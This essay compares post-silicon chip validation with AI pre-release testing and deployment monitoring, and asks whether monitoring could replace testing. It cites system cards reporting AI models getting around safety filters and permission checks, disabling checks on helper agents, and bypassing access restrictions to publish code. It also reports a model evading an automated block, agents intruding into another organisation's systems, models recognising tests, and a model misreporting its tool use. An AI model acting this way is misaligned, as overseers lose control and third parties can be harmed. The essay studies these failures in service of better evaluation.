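# Can Monitoring After Release Replace AI Testing Before It? A Comparison with Chip Validation

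## How chips and AI models are checked before and after release

Post-silicon validation is the testing of manufactured computer chips before mass production and sale. Engineers have already checked the design extensively in simulators, but they still expect to find bugs in the real chip that the simulators missed. More defects are found after the chips are sold, and chipmakers publish lists of these and fix some with patches. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) follow a process that looks similar. They test a model before release, monitor it in use, and change or replace it when it misbehaves.

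Chip engineers find bugs in physical chips that earlier checks missed, and they can fix processors already in people's laptops. By analogy, AI developers might be able to do much less testing before release, or none, and find failures through real use. Whether chips support that idea depends on which stage of a chip's life corresponds to which stage of a model's. The stages are easy to mismatch because "post-silicon" work starts when the first chips come back from the factory, while "post-deployment" work starts when people begin to use the product.

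### The life of a chip

A modern chip often combines about a hundred ready-made circuit blocks, such as processor cores and memory controllers. In *Post-Silicon Validation in the SoC Era*, Mishra, Morad and colleagues (2017) divide the checking of such a chip into work before it is manufactured, work on manufactured chips, and work in the field. They cite an estimate that validation takes about 70 percent of total design time and resources.

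*Pre-silicon verification* is the checking of a chip's design before any chip is made. Engineers work from a specification to write a detailed description of the circuit in code. They then review that description, simulate it, run it on emulators (reconfigurable hardware that imitates the circuit) and prove some of its properties mathematically. When the design seems mature enough, the company sends it to the factory, a step called tape-out.

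Post-silicon validation begins when the first chips, called *first silicon*, come back from the factory. Getting one to switch on reliably can take a few days to a week. Engineers can then run real operating systems and applications at full speed, which a simulator is far too slow to do.

A bug found at this stage is hard to fix because engineers can't edit a finished circuit like code. Correcting the hardware takes a *respin*, in which the company redesigns the chip, checks it again and pays to manufacture it again. Each resulting version is called a *stepping*. Mishra and colleagues point out that no company can afford a stepping for every bug, so engineers look for a *workaround*, a way of using the chip that avoids the defect without removing it. They then keep looking for other bugs on the same flawed silicon.

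Managers then decide whether to start mass production or cancel the product, a step the industry calls product release qualification. They look at how many bugs are still turning up and of what kind, power consumption, performance, and how well the chip tolerates electrical noise. They usually decide under pressure, because the company set the launch date long in advance, sometimes by years, to catch a shopping season. Even so, a chip can fail qualification.

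Manufacturers also test each chip they mass-produce. *Postsilicon Verification* (Yang, 2010) lists this testing as a process separate from both pre-silicon and post-silicon validation. It is meant to catch manufacturing defects in individual chips, not design flaws, which would be present in every chip.

Once a chip is on sale, a known defect that its maker has published is called an *erratum* (plural *errata*). For some errata, the maker can send out a *microcode patch*, an update to the low-level instructions inside a processor that changes how it behaves. Mishra and colleagues classify this work as "on-field survivability", by which they mean whatever engineers do to limit the damage from malfunctions that appear in use. They acknowledge that one could argue this isn't validation, since it happens on demand, at the customer's site, and without a planned schedule. They include it mainly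 because it relies on the same debugging hardware.

Survivability is also limited because a patch can change only what the designers made changeable. They have to build in the means of repair years earlier, before anyone knows what will need repairing. There is little time to make a repair, because attackers may be able to exploit a flaw once it becomes public. If the built-in features cannot fix a malfunction, the company may have to recall the product, at a cost that Mishra and colleagues put at millions to billions of dollars.

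They describe the sequence as a continuum. As the chip moves from simulator to laboratory to field, it meets increasingly complex use, which exposes bugs that the earlier phases could not. But it also gets harder to see what is happening inside the chip, each bug costs more, and there is less time to deal with it.

### The life of an AI model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by an international panel of experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. They then pre-train a model on it, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they adjust the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Next, they combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters, to make a usable system. They then deploy the system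 and, in the last stage, monitor and update it.

In that scheme, testing is part of post-training rather than a separate stage. Developers alternate between adjusting the model and testing it until they are satisfied with the results. They work this way because they have no blueprint of a model's behaviour to check beforehand, as engineers do with a chip. The behaviour comes from training, and developers mostly have to run the model to find out what it is. The closest thing to pre-silicon verification is testing "snapshots", the partly trained versions that developers save along the way, but these are already working models.

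*Pre-release evaluation* means testing a trained model before the public can use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that such evaluations are now common, but that developers run most of them in controlled settings that can't reproduce the variety of real use.

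After testing a model and before releasing it to the public, the company that built it often uses it for its own work, which is called *internal deployment*. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports how the company tested the model, describes one such period in unusual detail. Anthropic had previously let staff use a snapshot of a model as soon as the tests run during training looked acceptable. Early signs suggested that this model would be much more capable than its predecessors, so for the first time the company held it back for 24 hours while a small team ran roughly a dozen assessments in parallel. In one of them, the team gave the model a week's worth of real requests that staff had made to earlier coding agents.

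The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic opened the model to its own staff on February 24. It discovered the most worrying behaviour only afterwards, while monitoring internal use, and changed the training at several points in response. It eventually gave the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

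Its competitor OpenAI now has a similar gate. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI staff could not use the model until it had passed a set of alignment evaluations, and their use was restricted at first. A monitoring system watched the model whenever it was used with tools and alerted people who could stop it.

*Release* means making a model or chip available to customers or the public. AI models are rarely released to everyone at once. In a *staged rollout*, the developer widens access in steps so that early failures reach few users. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations on the first day and promised it to paying subscribers and outside programmers over the following days, with the more advanced cybersecurity functions to come later. Testing can continue during a rollout, as it did when OpenAI first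 released the earlier GPT-5.6 as a preview. Differences in access can also be permanent. Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners without some of those safeguards.

Once a model is in use, by staff or the public, its developer can do *deployment monitoring*, which is watching that use for failures. If the developer finds a failure, it can make a *model update* by replacing or retraining the model, or by changing the instructions and filters around it. It can also do a *rollback*, which is withdrawing a new version and restoring the old one. A *repair channel* is a maker's means of changing a product already in use. An *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, has almost no repair channel, because the developer can't recall or update copies on other people's machines.

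An update is a new version of the product, and someone has to test it too. When OpenAI replaced two of its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, it ran safety evaluations on the new versions, while the July versions stayed in use in two of its products. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists further system cards and addenda for updates that followed in October. An updated model is rather like a new stepping of a chip, except that steppings are slow and expensive, while these updates came out within months of each other. Relying on updates therefore gives a developer more versions to evaluate before release.

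### Matching the stages

| Stage | Chip | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Before a finished product exists | Design and pre-silicon verification | Data collection and training, with tests of snapshots |
| The first working product | First silicon | A trained model |
| Testing it before customers have it | Post-silicon validation | Pre-release evaluation |
| Real work inside the company | No close counterpart | Internal deployment, with monitoring |
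| The decision to go ahead | Product release qualification | Release decision |
| Making copies | Mass production, with a test of every chip | Copying a file; the copies are identical |
| Reaching customers | Sale | Staged rollout, then general release |
| Failures in customers' hands | On-field survivability | Deployment monitoring |
| Repair | Workarounds and microcode patches; a respin for chips not yet made | Model updates and rollback |

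The third row matters most. Post-silicon validation happens to a finished chip before any customer owns it, so its counterpart is testing a finished model before release. It is therefore not a precedent for releasing a model first and testing it later. Monitoring a released model corresponds to on-field survivability, the work chipmakers do after the sale, which Mishra and colleagues hesitate to call validation.

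Internal deployment fits the table poorly because the model is already doing real work before its release. Rao and colleagues define "post-deployment" as any time after a system enters "at least partial working operation", which on a natural reading includes a model used only by its makers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies should govern such use, accordingly recommends evaluations before internal deployment begins, not just before the public launch.

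Three differences between the fields matter for this comparison. First, a model used only inside a company can still cause harm outside it, unlike a chip in a laboratory rack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions an incident in which AI agents broke into another organisation's systems while the company was still evaluating them. This risk is a reason to test earlier. Second, a model, unlike a chip, can sometimes detect that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. This is a reason to trust the tests less. Both differences count against AI developers who want to rely on repair after release. The third favours them, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once, while a chipmaker cannot swap the chips it has sold.

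### What people might mean by relying on monitoring

The idea that AI developers can rely on monitoring could be any of these:

1. Monitoring *adds* to pre-release evaluation. It finds failures that tests miss, so developers should do both.
2. Monitoring *justifies less* pre-release evaluation. A developer that can spot and fix failures quickly may reasonably test less before release.
3. Monitoring *replaces* pre-release evaluation. A developer with good enough monitoring and repair need not test beforehand at all.

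Hardly anyone disputes that monitoring is useful. Rao and colleagues, who held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers, conclude that developers need to "complement" pre-release evaluation with measurement after deployment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that both NIST's guidance on generative AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI call for monitoring after deployment as part of risk analysis. These sources support adding monitoring to pre-release tests, but none of them justifies dropping the tests.

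In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that testing before public release is an inadequate framework because the tests come too late, after a company's own staff have begun to use the model and after thieves could have stolen it. METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Although it also recommends putting more emphasis on other policies "instead of more pre-deployment testing", it says in a footnote that such testing is probably necessary and that companies should not stop doing it.

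In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI writes that monitoring for misaligned behaviour "cannot replace alignment". This is about how to train a model and does not settle how much testing a well-monitored model needs, though it could be misread as a claim that monitoring cannot replace testing.

The claim that monitoring justifies *less* testing is more plausible than the claim that it justifies none. A chipmaker with a fixed launch date goes into production once its chip is good enough, and presumably it can stop testing a little sooner if it knows it will be able to patch what it missed. An AI developer also has limited people and time, so another week of testing leaves one less week for building a better monitor. Whether it makes sense to test less, or not at all, depends on what each kind of checking catches, how quickly, and whether a repair can still undo the harm.

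## Post-silicon validation: testing the finished chip before it is sold

Chipmakers test finished chips because simulators are too slow to run more than a small fraction of what a chip will do in use. But engineers can see everything happening inside a simulated circuit. They can't see most of what happens inside a physical chip, where tests run faster, and much of post-silicon validation involves working around this limit.

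### Why simulation is too slow

Engineers usually simulate a chip from its register-transfer level (RTL) description, the code that specifies what the circuit stores and computes at each tick of its clock. The simulator calculates one tick at a time, and Mishra and colleagues estimate that it runs about a billion times slower than the finished chip. At that rate, simulating one second of the chip's operation takes almost 32 years.

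Their article is inconsistent about this, though. Elsewhere they write that one second of chip time takes "several days or weeks" to simulate, which implies a slowdown of a few hundred thousand to a few million times.

Recent measurements on a single processor core agree with the smaller slowdown. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GSIM*, timed a widely used simulator called Verilator as it started the Linux operating system on XiangShan, an advanced open-source processor design. Verilator simulated about 900 clock ticks per second. A chip running at 3 gigahertz completes three billion, so simulating one second of its operation would take about 39 days. Simulation speed depends heavily on the size of the design, and a simple processor designed by an undergraduate ran a thousand times faster than XiangShan on the same simulator.

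A billionfold slowdown is plausible for a much larger chip. IBM's POWER8 server processor ran more than a million times slower on an accelerator, a machine for running chip designs before manufacture, than as a real chip. Mishra and colleagues say that such machines are a hundred to a thousand times faster than an RTL simulator. Multiplying these figures suggests that POWER8 would run between a hundred million and a billion times slower in simulation than as a real chip. So both of their figures could be right for different designs, although they don't explain the difference. Even at the slowdown measured for XiangShan, simulating a minute of use would take more than six years.

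Faster simulators help designers who wait on simulations every day, but they are still hundreds of thousands of times slower than the chip. Chen and colleagues built one that started Linux on XiangShan 7.34 times faster than Verilator did, which cuts the 39 days to a little over five. *ARMOR* (Tang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) processes several parts of a circuit with one sequence of instructions, and reports further speedups over the best existing simulators of 1.6 times on processor designs and 2.7 times on AI accelerators.

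A company can also run thousands of simulations in parallel. This works well for short tests, which are mostly what engineers simulate, usually on one circuit block at a time. It doesn't speed up a single long run, because each clock tick depends on the one before.

For longer runs before manufacture, engineers load the design onto an emulator or a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits they can reconfigure. Starting an operating system takes a few hours this way but only seconds on real silicon, where engineers can then test the combinations of hardware and software that customers will use. Mishra and colleagues say compatibility testing commonly covers more than a dozen operating systems, over a hundred peripherals and over 500 applications.

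A real chip also has physical properties that RTL code leaves out, such as heat and electrical noise. In *On the cusp of a validation wall* (2007), Patra, an Intel engineer, explained why the faults these cause are hard to catch. An error in the logic is present in every chip, so engineers can find it by testing any of them. But a marginal electrical fault might affect one chip in a thousand, and Intel could examine only a few hundred chips per million in detail.

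### What engineers can no longer see

In a simulator, engineers can look at any signal at any time. On an FPGA, they can watch a few thousand signals chosen in advance, and changing the selection means recompiling the design, which takes several hours. On a finished chip, they can watch about a hundred per run. They can switch between signals the designers wired up for observation, but they can't add new ones without manufacturing a revised chip. In Semiconductor Engineering's *The Problem With Post-Silicon Debug*, Stephen Bailey of the toolmaker Mentor says the wait for a new chip is three to six months.

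| | Simulator | FPGA or emulator | Finished chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hundreds of thousands to a billion times slower than the chip | 100 to 1,000 times faster than a simulator | Full speed |
| Signals visible in one run | All of them | Hundreds or thousands | About a hundred |
| Time to expose a signal nobody planned for | None | Hours, sometimes a day or two | Three to six months |

Engineers can record only a few of a chip's signals, and only for a short time. Signals inside the chip change much faster than its pins can carry data out, so the chip stores them in a small internal memory called a trace buffer. A typical trace buffer holds 128 signals for 2,048 clock ticks, which is less than a millionth of a second at 3 gigahertz.

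This problem is worse because chips often fail well after something goes wrong. If a bug writes a wrong value into memory, nothing happens until a program reads that value, perhaps thousands of ticks later. By then the trace buffer may hold no record of the original mistake. Test writers can shorten the delay with a technique called quick error detection, for instance by adding a read straight after every write.

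Some bugs leave no visible symptom during testing. Sazeides, Gerber and colleagues point out in *IDLD* that the usual post-silicon tests compare a program's final results with a reference or with the results of earlier runs, so a test passes if later operations cover up the bug's effects. Their example is the part of a processor that assigns storage slots for intermediate results. A bug there can lose a slot or assign one slot to two uses, and the program may still run correctly for millions of clock cycles. The same bug may then do damage in a customer's program. They propose a small circuit that checks on every cycle that no slot is missing or duplicated.

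Engineers can miss a bug even when a test running at full speed on real hardware triggers it. Some of these bugs reach the market, and chipmakers publish them as errata.

### From a failed test to a respin

Mishra and colleagues describe the steps that follow a failure, using standard industry names. If a test crashes the chip, for example, engineers first rule out simple causes, such as a disconnected power supply or a switch in the wrong position. If these don't explain the failure, they call it a *pre-sighting*.

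Next the engineers try to reproduce the failure, which can be very hard because many failures need several things to coincide. In one example from the article, two circuit blocks send messages to a third within a tick of each other, when the third has room for only one more. Its queue overflows and eventually the system crashes, but the engineers see only the crash. They rerun the test with different software, settings and temperatures until they find a recipe that produces the crash dependably. The failure then becomes a *sighting*. Because the chip is so fast, a failure that appears once every few runs is dependable enough to work with.

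A sighting gets its own debugging team, made up of people who designed and built the relevant features. Once the team has a plan for dealing with the failure, the sighting officially becomes a *bug*. The team then looks for the root cause, which may be in a different part of the chip from the symptom.

If the cause seems to be an error in the logic, the engineers usually go back to the simulator, where they can see every signal. Replaying the original run there would take far too long, so they have to devise a much shorter sequence of events that triggers the same fault. Mishra and colleagues say that most of the creative effort in post-silicon work goes into this step. Engineers therefore still need the simulator to explain the failures they find on the finished chip.

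Engineers also have to guess which failures share a cause before anyone knows what the causes are. A single design error might crash the system in one test and freeze it in another, and a company with a fixed launch date doesn't want two teams looking for the same error. Sazeides and colleagues write that locating a bug can take several weeks or even months.

A respin for every bug would take too long as well as cost too much. Each respin takes three to six months, so fixing twenty bugs one at a time would take five to ten years. Engineers therefore look for a workaround as soon as they find a bug, often before they understand it.

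The workaround must suppress the bug without hiding others. Engineers could stop the crashes from a faulty cache (a small, fast memory) by switching it off, but they would then learn nothing more about the cache. When a corrected design is ready, the team has to check that the fix works and hasn't introduced a new error.

### Debugging hardware has to come first

Engineers can observe a signal inside a chip only if a wire carries it to a pin or a trace buffer. Designers have to include that wire before the first chip exists, when nobody knows what the bugs will be. They choose which signals to connect mostly by experience, and they find out that they left out an important one when an investigation stalls without it.

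Engineers call this kind of preparation *design for debug*. It includes the trace buffers, controls for overriding the chip's settings, and scan chains, which link the chip's storage elements so that engineers can read its internal state. Scan chains were originally used to find manufacturing defects. Mishra and colleagues cite estimates that debugging hardware takes up 20 percent or more of the area of some chips. The manufacturer gives up that space on every chip it sells, not just on the few in its laboratory.

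Engineers can deduce some unrecorded signal values from the recorded ones. An AND gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1, so an engineer who has recorded a 1 at the output also knows the inputs. In one worked example, recording two signals for five ticks gives ten values, from which an engineer can deduce 16 more. Academic researchers often rank signals by how many other values can be deduced from them. Mishra and colleagues know of no report of a chipmaker using such a ranking. One reason is that the ranking doesn't take into account what the signals are for.

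Debugging hardware also gives attackers a way to reach encryption keys and other secrets, and several well-known hacks have used it. A company might remove it for this reason, but then its engineers would struggle to validate the chip and would lose features they need for repairs after sale. Power saving can also interfere with debugging, because the path from a signal to the trace buffer may run through a block that the chip has switched off. Engineers can disable power saving while they investigate, but then they can't test it.

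The preparation involves much more than circuits. Engineers start planning the tests at about the same time as the product, and they write special operating systems and analysis tools for the chip while its design is still changing. It isn't unusual for a team to trace a failure to the debugging software rather than the chip.

### IBM's POWER8

The article's most detailed example is IBM's POWER8, a chip with 12 cores and more than five billion transistors. Two of the article's authors worked at IBM, so this is a company's account of its own success, but it includes figures.

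IBM's post-silicon team started work when the designers had settled only the chip's main features. It wrote programs called exercisers, which run directly on the processor without an operating system. An exerciser generates a random test, runs it, checks the result and repeats this indefinitely. The team tried the exercisers on an accelerator before any chips existed, and these trials found about 1 percent of the bugs that IBM found before manufacture.

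The designers also built circuits called irritators into the chip to disrupt it at random, for example by making the processor discard the instructions it was working on. These let the team push the chip into rare states without writing a program to reach them. A special mode made the chip repeat a run exactly, clock tick for clock tick. Engineers could then record a different slice of the same failure each time and piece the slices together, which partly made up for the small trace buffers.

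Exercisers checked results mainly by running each test several times and comparing the outcomes. This caught some of the toughest bugs in POWER8, but it sometimes detected an error billions of clock ticks after it occurred, and those failures were very hard to debug. The method would presumably also miss an error that produced the same wrong result every time.

Post-silicon validation found about 1 percent of all POWER8 bugs, half of them in the first three months. Engineers took about six days on average to trace a high-severity bug to its cause, and about ten days for a low- or medium-severity one. They traced nine out of ten high-severity bugs in 12 days or less. Mishra and colleagues credit the team's experience for the faster tracing of high-severity bugs. Engineers could formally rate a bug only after they understood it, so they must have guessed early which ones were serious.

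IBM found only one percent of the bugs on finished chips, so it did most of its bug-finding earlier. That doesn't mean it could have skipped testing finished chips, because reviews, simulation, mathematical proof and the accelerator had all missed these bugs. A count of bugs also doesn't measure how much harm each would have done in a customer's server.

### Did chipmakers shift their checking to this stage?

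There is some evidence that chipmakers came to rely less on checking designs and more on testing real chips, a shift that AI developers might cite as a precedent for testing later. Patra reports that Intel had one person in post-silicon validation for every five in design in 2002, and one for every three in 2005. If the number of designers stayed the same, the post-silicon teams grew by two-thirds in three years. Their equipment also became much more expensive with each generation of chips.

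Rupert Baines told Semiconductor Engineering that tape-out comes roughly halfway through a project and that costs are rising in the second half. He ran UltraSoC, which supplied on-chip monitoring technology, so he had a commercial interest in making this point. Mishra and colleagues write in their conclusion that, according to many studies, post-silicon validation accounts for up to half of the overall cost.

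Yet the same paper describes pre-silicon work as "the bulk" of validation. The two statements can both be true, because companies can do most of their checking before manufacture and still spend a great deal afterwards if each late bug costs much more to track down.

Intel's ratio doesn't show a shift away from earlier checking either. It compares post-silicon staff with designers and doesn't measure how many people were verifying the design in simulation, a group that could also have grown. Patra wanted engineers to prevent and detect bugs earlier in the process and didn't think the trend should be encouraged. He described post-silicon validation as expensive, laborious and poorly connected to the work before it, with hardly any tests carrying over automatically from one to the other.

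Some accounts, mostly anonymous, also describe Intel cutting back on validation. Luu's *We saw some really bad Intel CPU bugs in 2015* quotes an online commenter who claimed to have worked in an Intel validation group until about mid-2014. The commenter said the head of validation told staff in late 2013 that they had to move faster because competitors did, and that Intel couldn't live forever in the shadow of the "FDIV bug", a flaw in the 1990s Pentium processor that gave wrong answers to some divisions. The commenter took this as a hint to cut corners.

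Luu, an engineer who had worked for a maker of Intel-compatible processors, tried to confirm the speech and couldn't. Another anonymous commenter called the account accurate, but had left Intel in mid-2013, before the speech supposedly happened. Someone Luu knew hadn't heard the speech either, but remembered managers talking constantly about "velocity" around that time. Intel's validators probably felt pressed to hurry. Even if every detail is true, though, these people were describing a company that did less validation, not one that had found a better place to do it, and they expected more bugs as a result.

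### The fall in first-silicon success

In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Harry Foster, chief verification scientist at Siemens, reports that only 5 percent of survey respondents working on chips had first-silicon success in 2026, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. First-silicon success means that a chip can go into production without a respin. Siemens, which sells verification software, runs the survey with the Wilson Research Group.

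The survey had 604 participants, according to Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), published on Siemens's training site. Of these, 320 worked on chips with fixed circuits and 284 on FPGA projects. The 5 percent refers to the first group, or about 16 people. Although that number is small, the fall from 14.4 percent is too large to be due to chance if the 2024 group was of similar size and both groups were representative.

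It is harder to tell whether they were representative. From 2007 to 2022, the survey recruited participants from industry lists, including the membership of Siemens's own training site. Since 2024 it has used a commercial sample provider and screened people for relevant experience. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against treating figures from before and after the change as equivalent. An unusually large number of people also skipped certain questions in 2024, though this problem had largely gone away by 2026.

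This matters for the long decline often reported in the press. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives success rates of 32 percent for 2020, 24 percent for 2022 and 14 percent for 2024. Recruitment changed between the last two surveys in that series, so some of the drop between them may reflect who answered. The fall from 2024 to 2026 avoids this problem but has a milder one, because a larger share of the 2026 participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right.

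Siemens doesn't name a cause, and Foster writes that the study doesn't establish that any individual factor lowers first-silicon success. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) suggests that more failures now come from interactions between hardware, software and power management, which engineers had checked separately. The survey can't confirm this interpretation.

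Siemens has been less cautious at other times. In its *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, published the year before, Foster attributed much of the trouble to carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that were new to designing chips and underestimated verification. He then recommended a Siemens product. The phrase "astonishing and shocking" in Flaherty's headline came from a Siemens executive while the company was promoting its verification tools. Siemens sponsors the survey and also sells verification software, so it benefits when chipmakers worry about verification. Independent figures would be stronger evidence, though Siemens' interest isn't a reason to think the survey's numbers are false.

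A respin isn't always a failure, either. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, a competitor of Siemens, says some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. Some companies that make advanced chips for their own use budget for a respin from the start. For them, first silicon is partly for testing, and a low rate of first-silicon success may reflect a decision to find certain bugs on real chips.

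That is probably the best case for saying that chipmakers have shifted some of their checking to a later stage, but that stage comes after simulation and still before sale. The extra validators at Intel worked on chips that no customer had bought, and a company that plans four respins plans to make several versions of a chip before it sells any. Chipmakers added this stage and kept the earlier ones. They could add it only because designers had set aside part of every chip to make the testing possible.

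The equivalent for an AI developer would be to decide early what it needs to see inside the model and record about its behaviour, since a failure that engineers can't observe or reproduce is very hard to fix.

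## What pre-release AI tests miss

Chip engineers test finished silicon partly because simulators are too slow to reach many bugs. AI developers avoid that problem by testing the finished model itself, but their tests still miss failures. Some failures are too rare to turn up in a test of practical size, and others arise in situations that no tester created. Many models can recognise a test and may behave differently in it. The model, its tools or its instructions may also change after testing ends. These gaps are the best argument for learning from real use, although better tests can catch some of these failures.

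### Failures too rare to turn up

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, and each test is an independent draw from the kind of conversation users will have. The chance of *n* tests in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean runs, a tester can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

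(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

After 100,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. Whether that is good enough depends on how much people use the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in use process billions a day.

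| Clean test runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures per billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 30,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

These rates are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. They hold only if the tests resemble real use. Even 30 million clean runs are no evidence about things users do that testers never tried. The tester must also be able to recognise a failure.

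Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching helper agents with the checks turned off. This happened in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. A failure that rare has at least a 90 percent chance of never appearing in a thousand tests, even if testers draw them from the same work.

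A developer can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model's answers vary, so a query that usually gets a refusal may get a harmful answer one time in ten thousand. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*. They estimate it by sending the query many times or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful answer.

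Much of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the forecast uses only the ten highest in the test. The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that the highest scores should fall near a straight line:

log(share of queries scoring above *s*) = *as* + *b*

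The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten points and extend the line. To forecast the worst of 90,000 queries, they find the score that only 1 query in 90,000 should exceed and convert that score back into a probability.

To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 900 queries, they forecast how likely the most effective of 90,000 queries was to elicit a harmful response, and 86 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the danger about a third of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the queries' scores instead of just the highest ones.

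They also found that a harmful answer can be likely across many queries even when no single query is likely to produce one. If 100,000 people each send a query with a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one person receives one is about 63 percent. A tester who records only passes and failures could easily miss this risk.

A tenfold margin of error is wide for a release decision, but it is much better than knowing only that 900 queries produced no failure. The method shares its larger limits with the rule of three. Jones and colleagues drew test queries and "deployment" queries from the same source, and their simulated attackers didn't adapt, whereas a real attacker who gets a refusal rewords the request. The researchers also never forecast for more than a thousand times as many queries as they tested. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries,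 but checking that directly would cost too much.

### Situations that no test contained

A test of any size can leave out the situation in which the model fails. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, gives the clearest recent example.

The general-purpose model that OpenAI says disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős was designed to work alone for very long periods. When the company allowed limited internal use under monitoring, it found failures that its existing evaluations had missed. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it.

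In one case, OpenAI was evaluating the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the messaging service Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit code publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour getting past the restrictions meant to block outside access and then submitting the code.

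OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it and used the method. Six successive record-setting entries cite it. One of them came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company, Prime Intellect, was evaluating on the same contest. The leak seems to have hurt nobody, but OpenAI couldn't undo it.

In another case, the model was supposed to solve a problem but tried to get other systems' private solutions instead. When an automated check blocked it, it changed its approach to get past the check and told the user why. OpenAI explains that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome. Its older evaluations suited models that worked for shorter periods.

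OpenAI paused internal access to the model and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as sessions went on, so it trained the model to remember them better. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, and it gave users a better view of what the model was doing. The company then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

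This is a good example of learning from use, but the company is reporting on itself and gives few rates. It doesn't say how many sessions it monitored, how often the model misbehaved, or what share of bad actions the new safeguards missed. Its idea of low severity is also debatable, since one of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, which failed only because it timed out.

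The account also doesn't clearly separate testing from use. OpenAI presents the GitHub incident as a lesson from internal use, although it happened during an evaluation. The evaluation measured how well the model could train another model, and it exposed a safety failure that OpenAI hadn't designed it to find. The company concludes that evaluations before deployment "remain essential" but that limited use reveals behaviour they miss.

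### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can make tests more like real use by building them from users' conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with the current model, after removing identifying information and leaving out users who haven't allowed their data to be used this way. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones. After release, the team makes the same measurements on real traffic to check its predictions.

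The team studied 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several releases of GPT-5 models. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one release to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's older tests also covered, it was right 92 percent of the time, against 54 percent for those tests. The older tests also use real conversations, but ones chosen because an earlier model had misbehaved in them, so they can show how a model handles hard cases without showing how often such cases come up.

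The simulation did less well against the guess that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, it beat that guess on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to its predecessor's, which made the guess hard to beat. The simulation beat it in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed substantially, which are the cases where a developer most needs a warning.

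Its worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the test replies came from a different software pipeline than the one that serves real users, a problem they say they have since fixed.

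The same behaviour is also the best evidence for the method. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team later found it by running its audit on a simulation of that release. OpenAI could therefore have discovered the behaviour before release instead of learning about it from use. However, this is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

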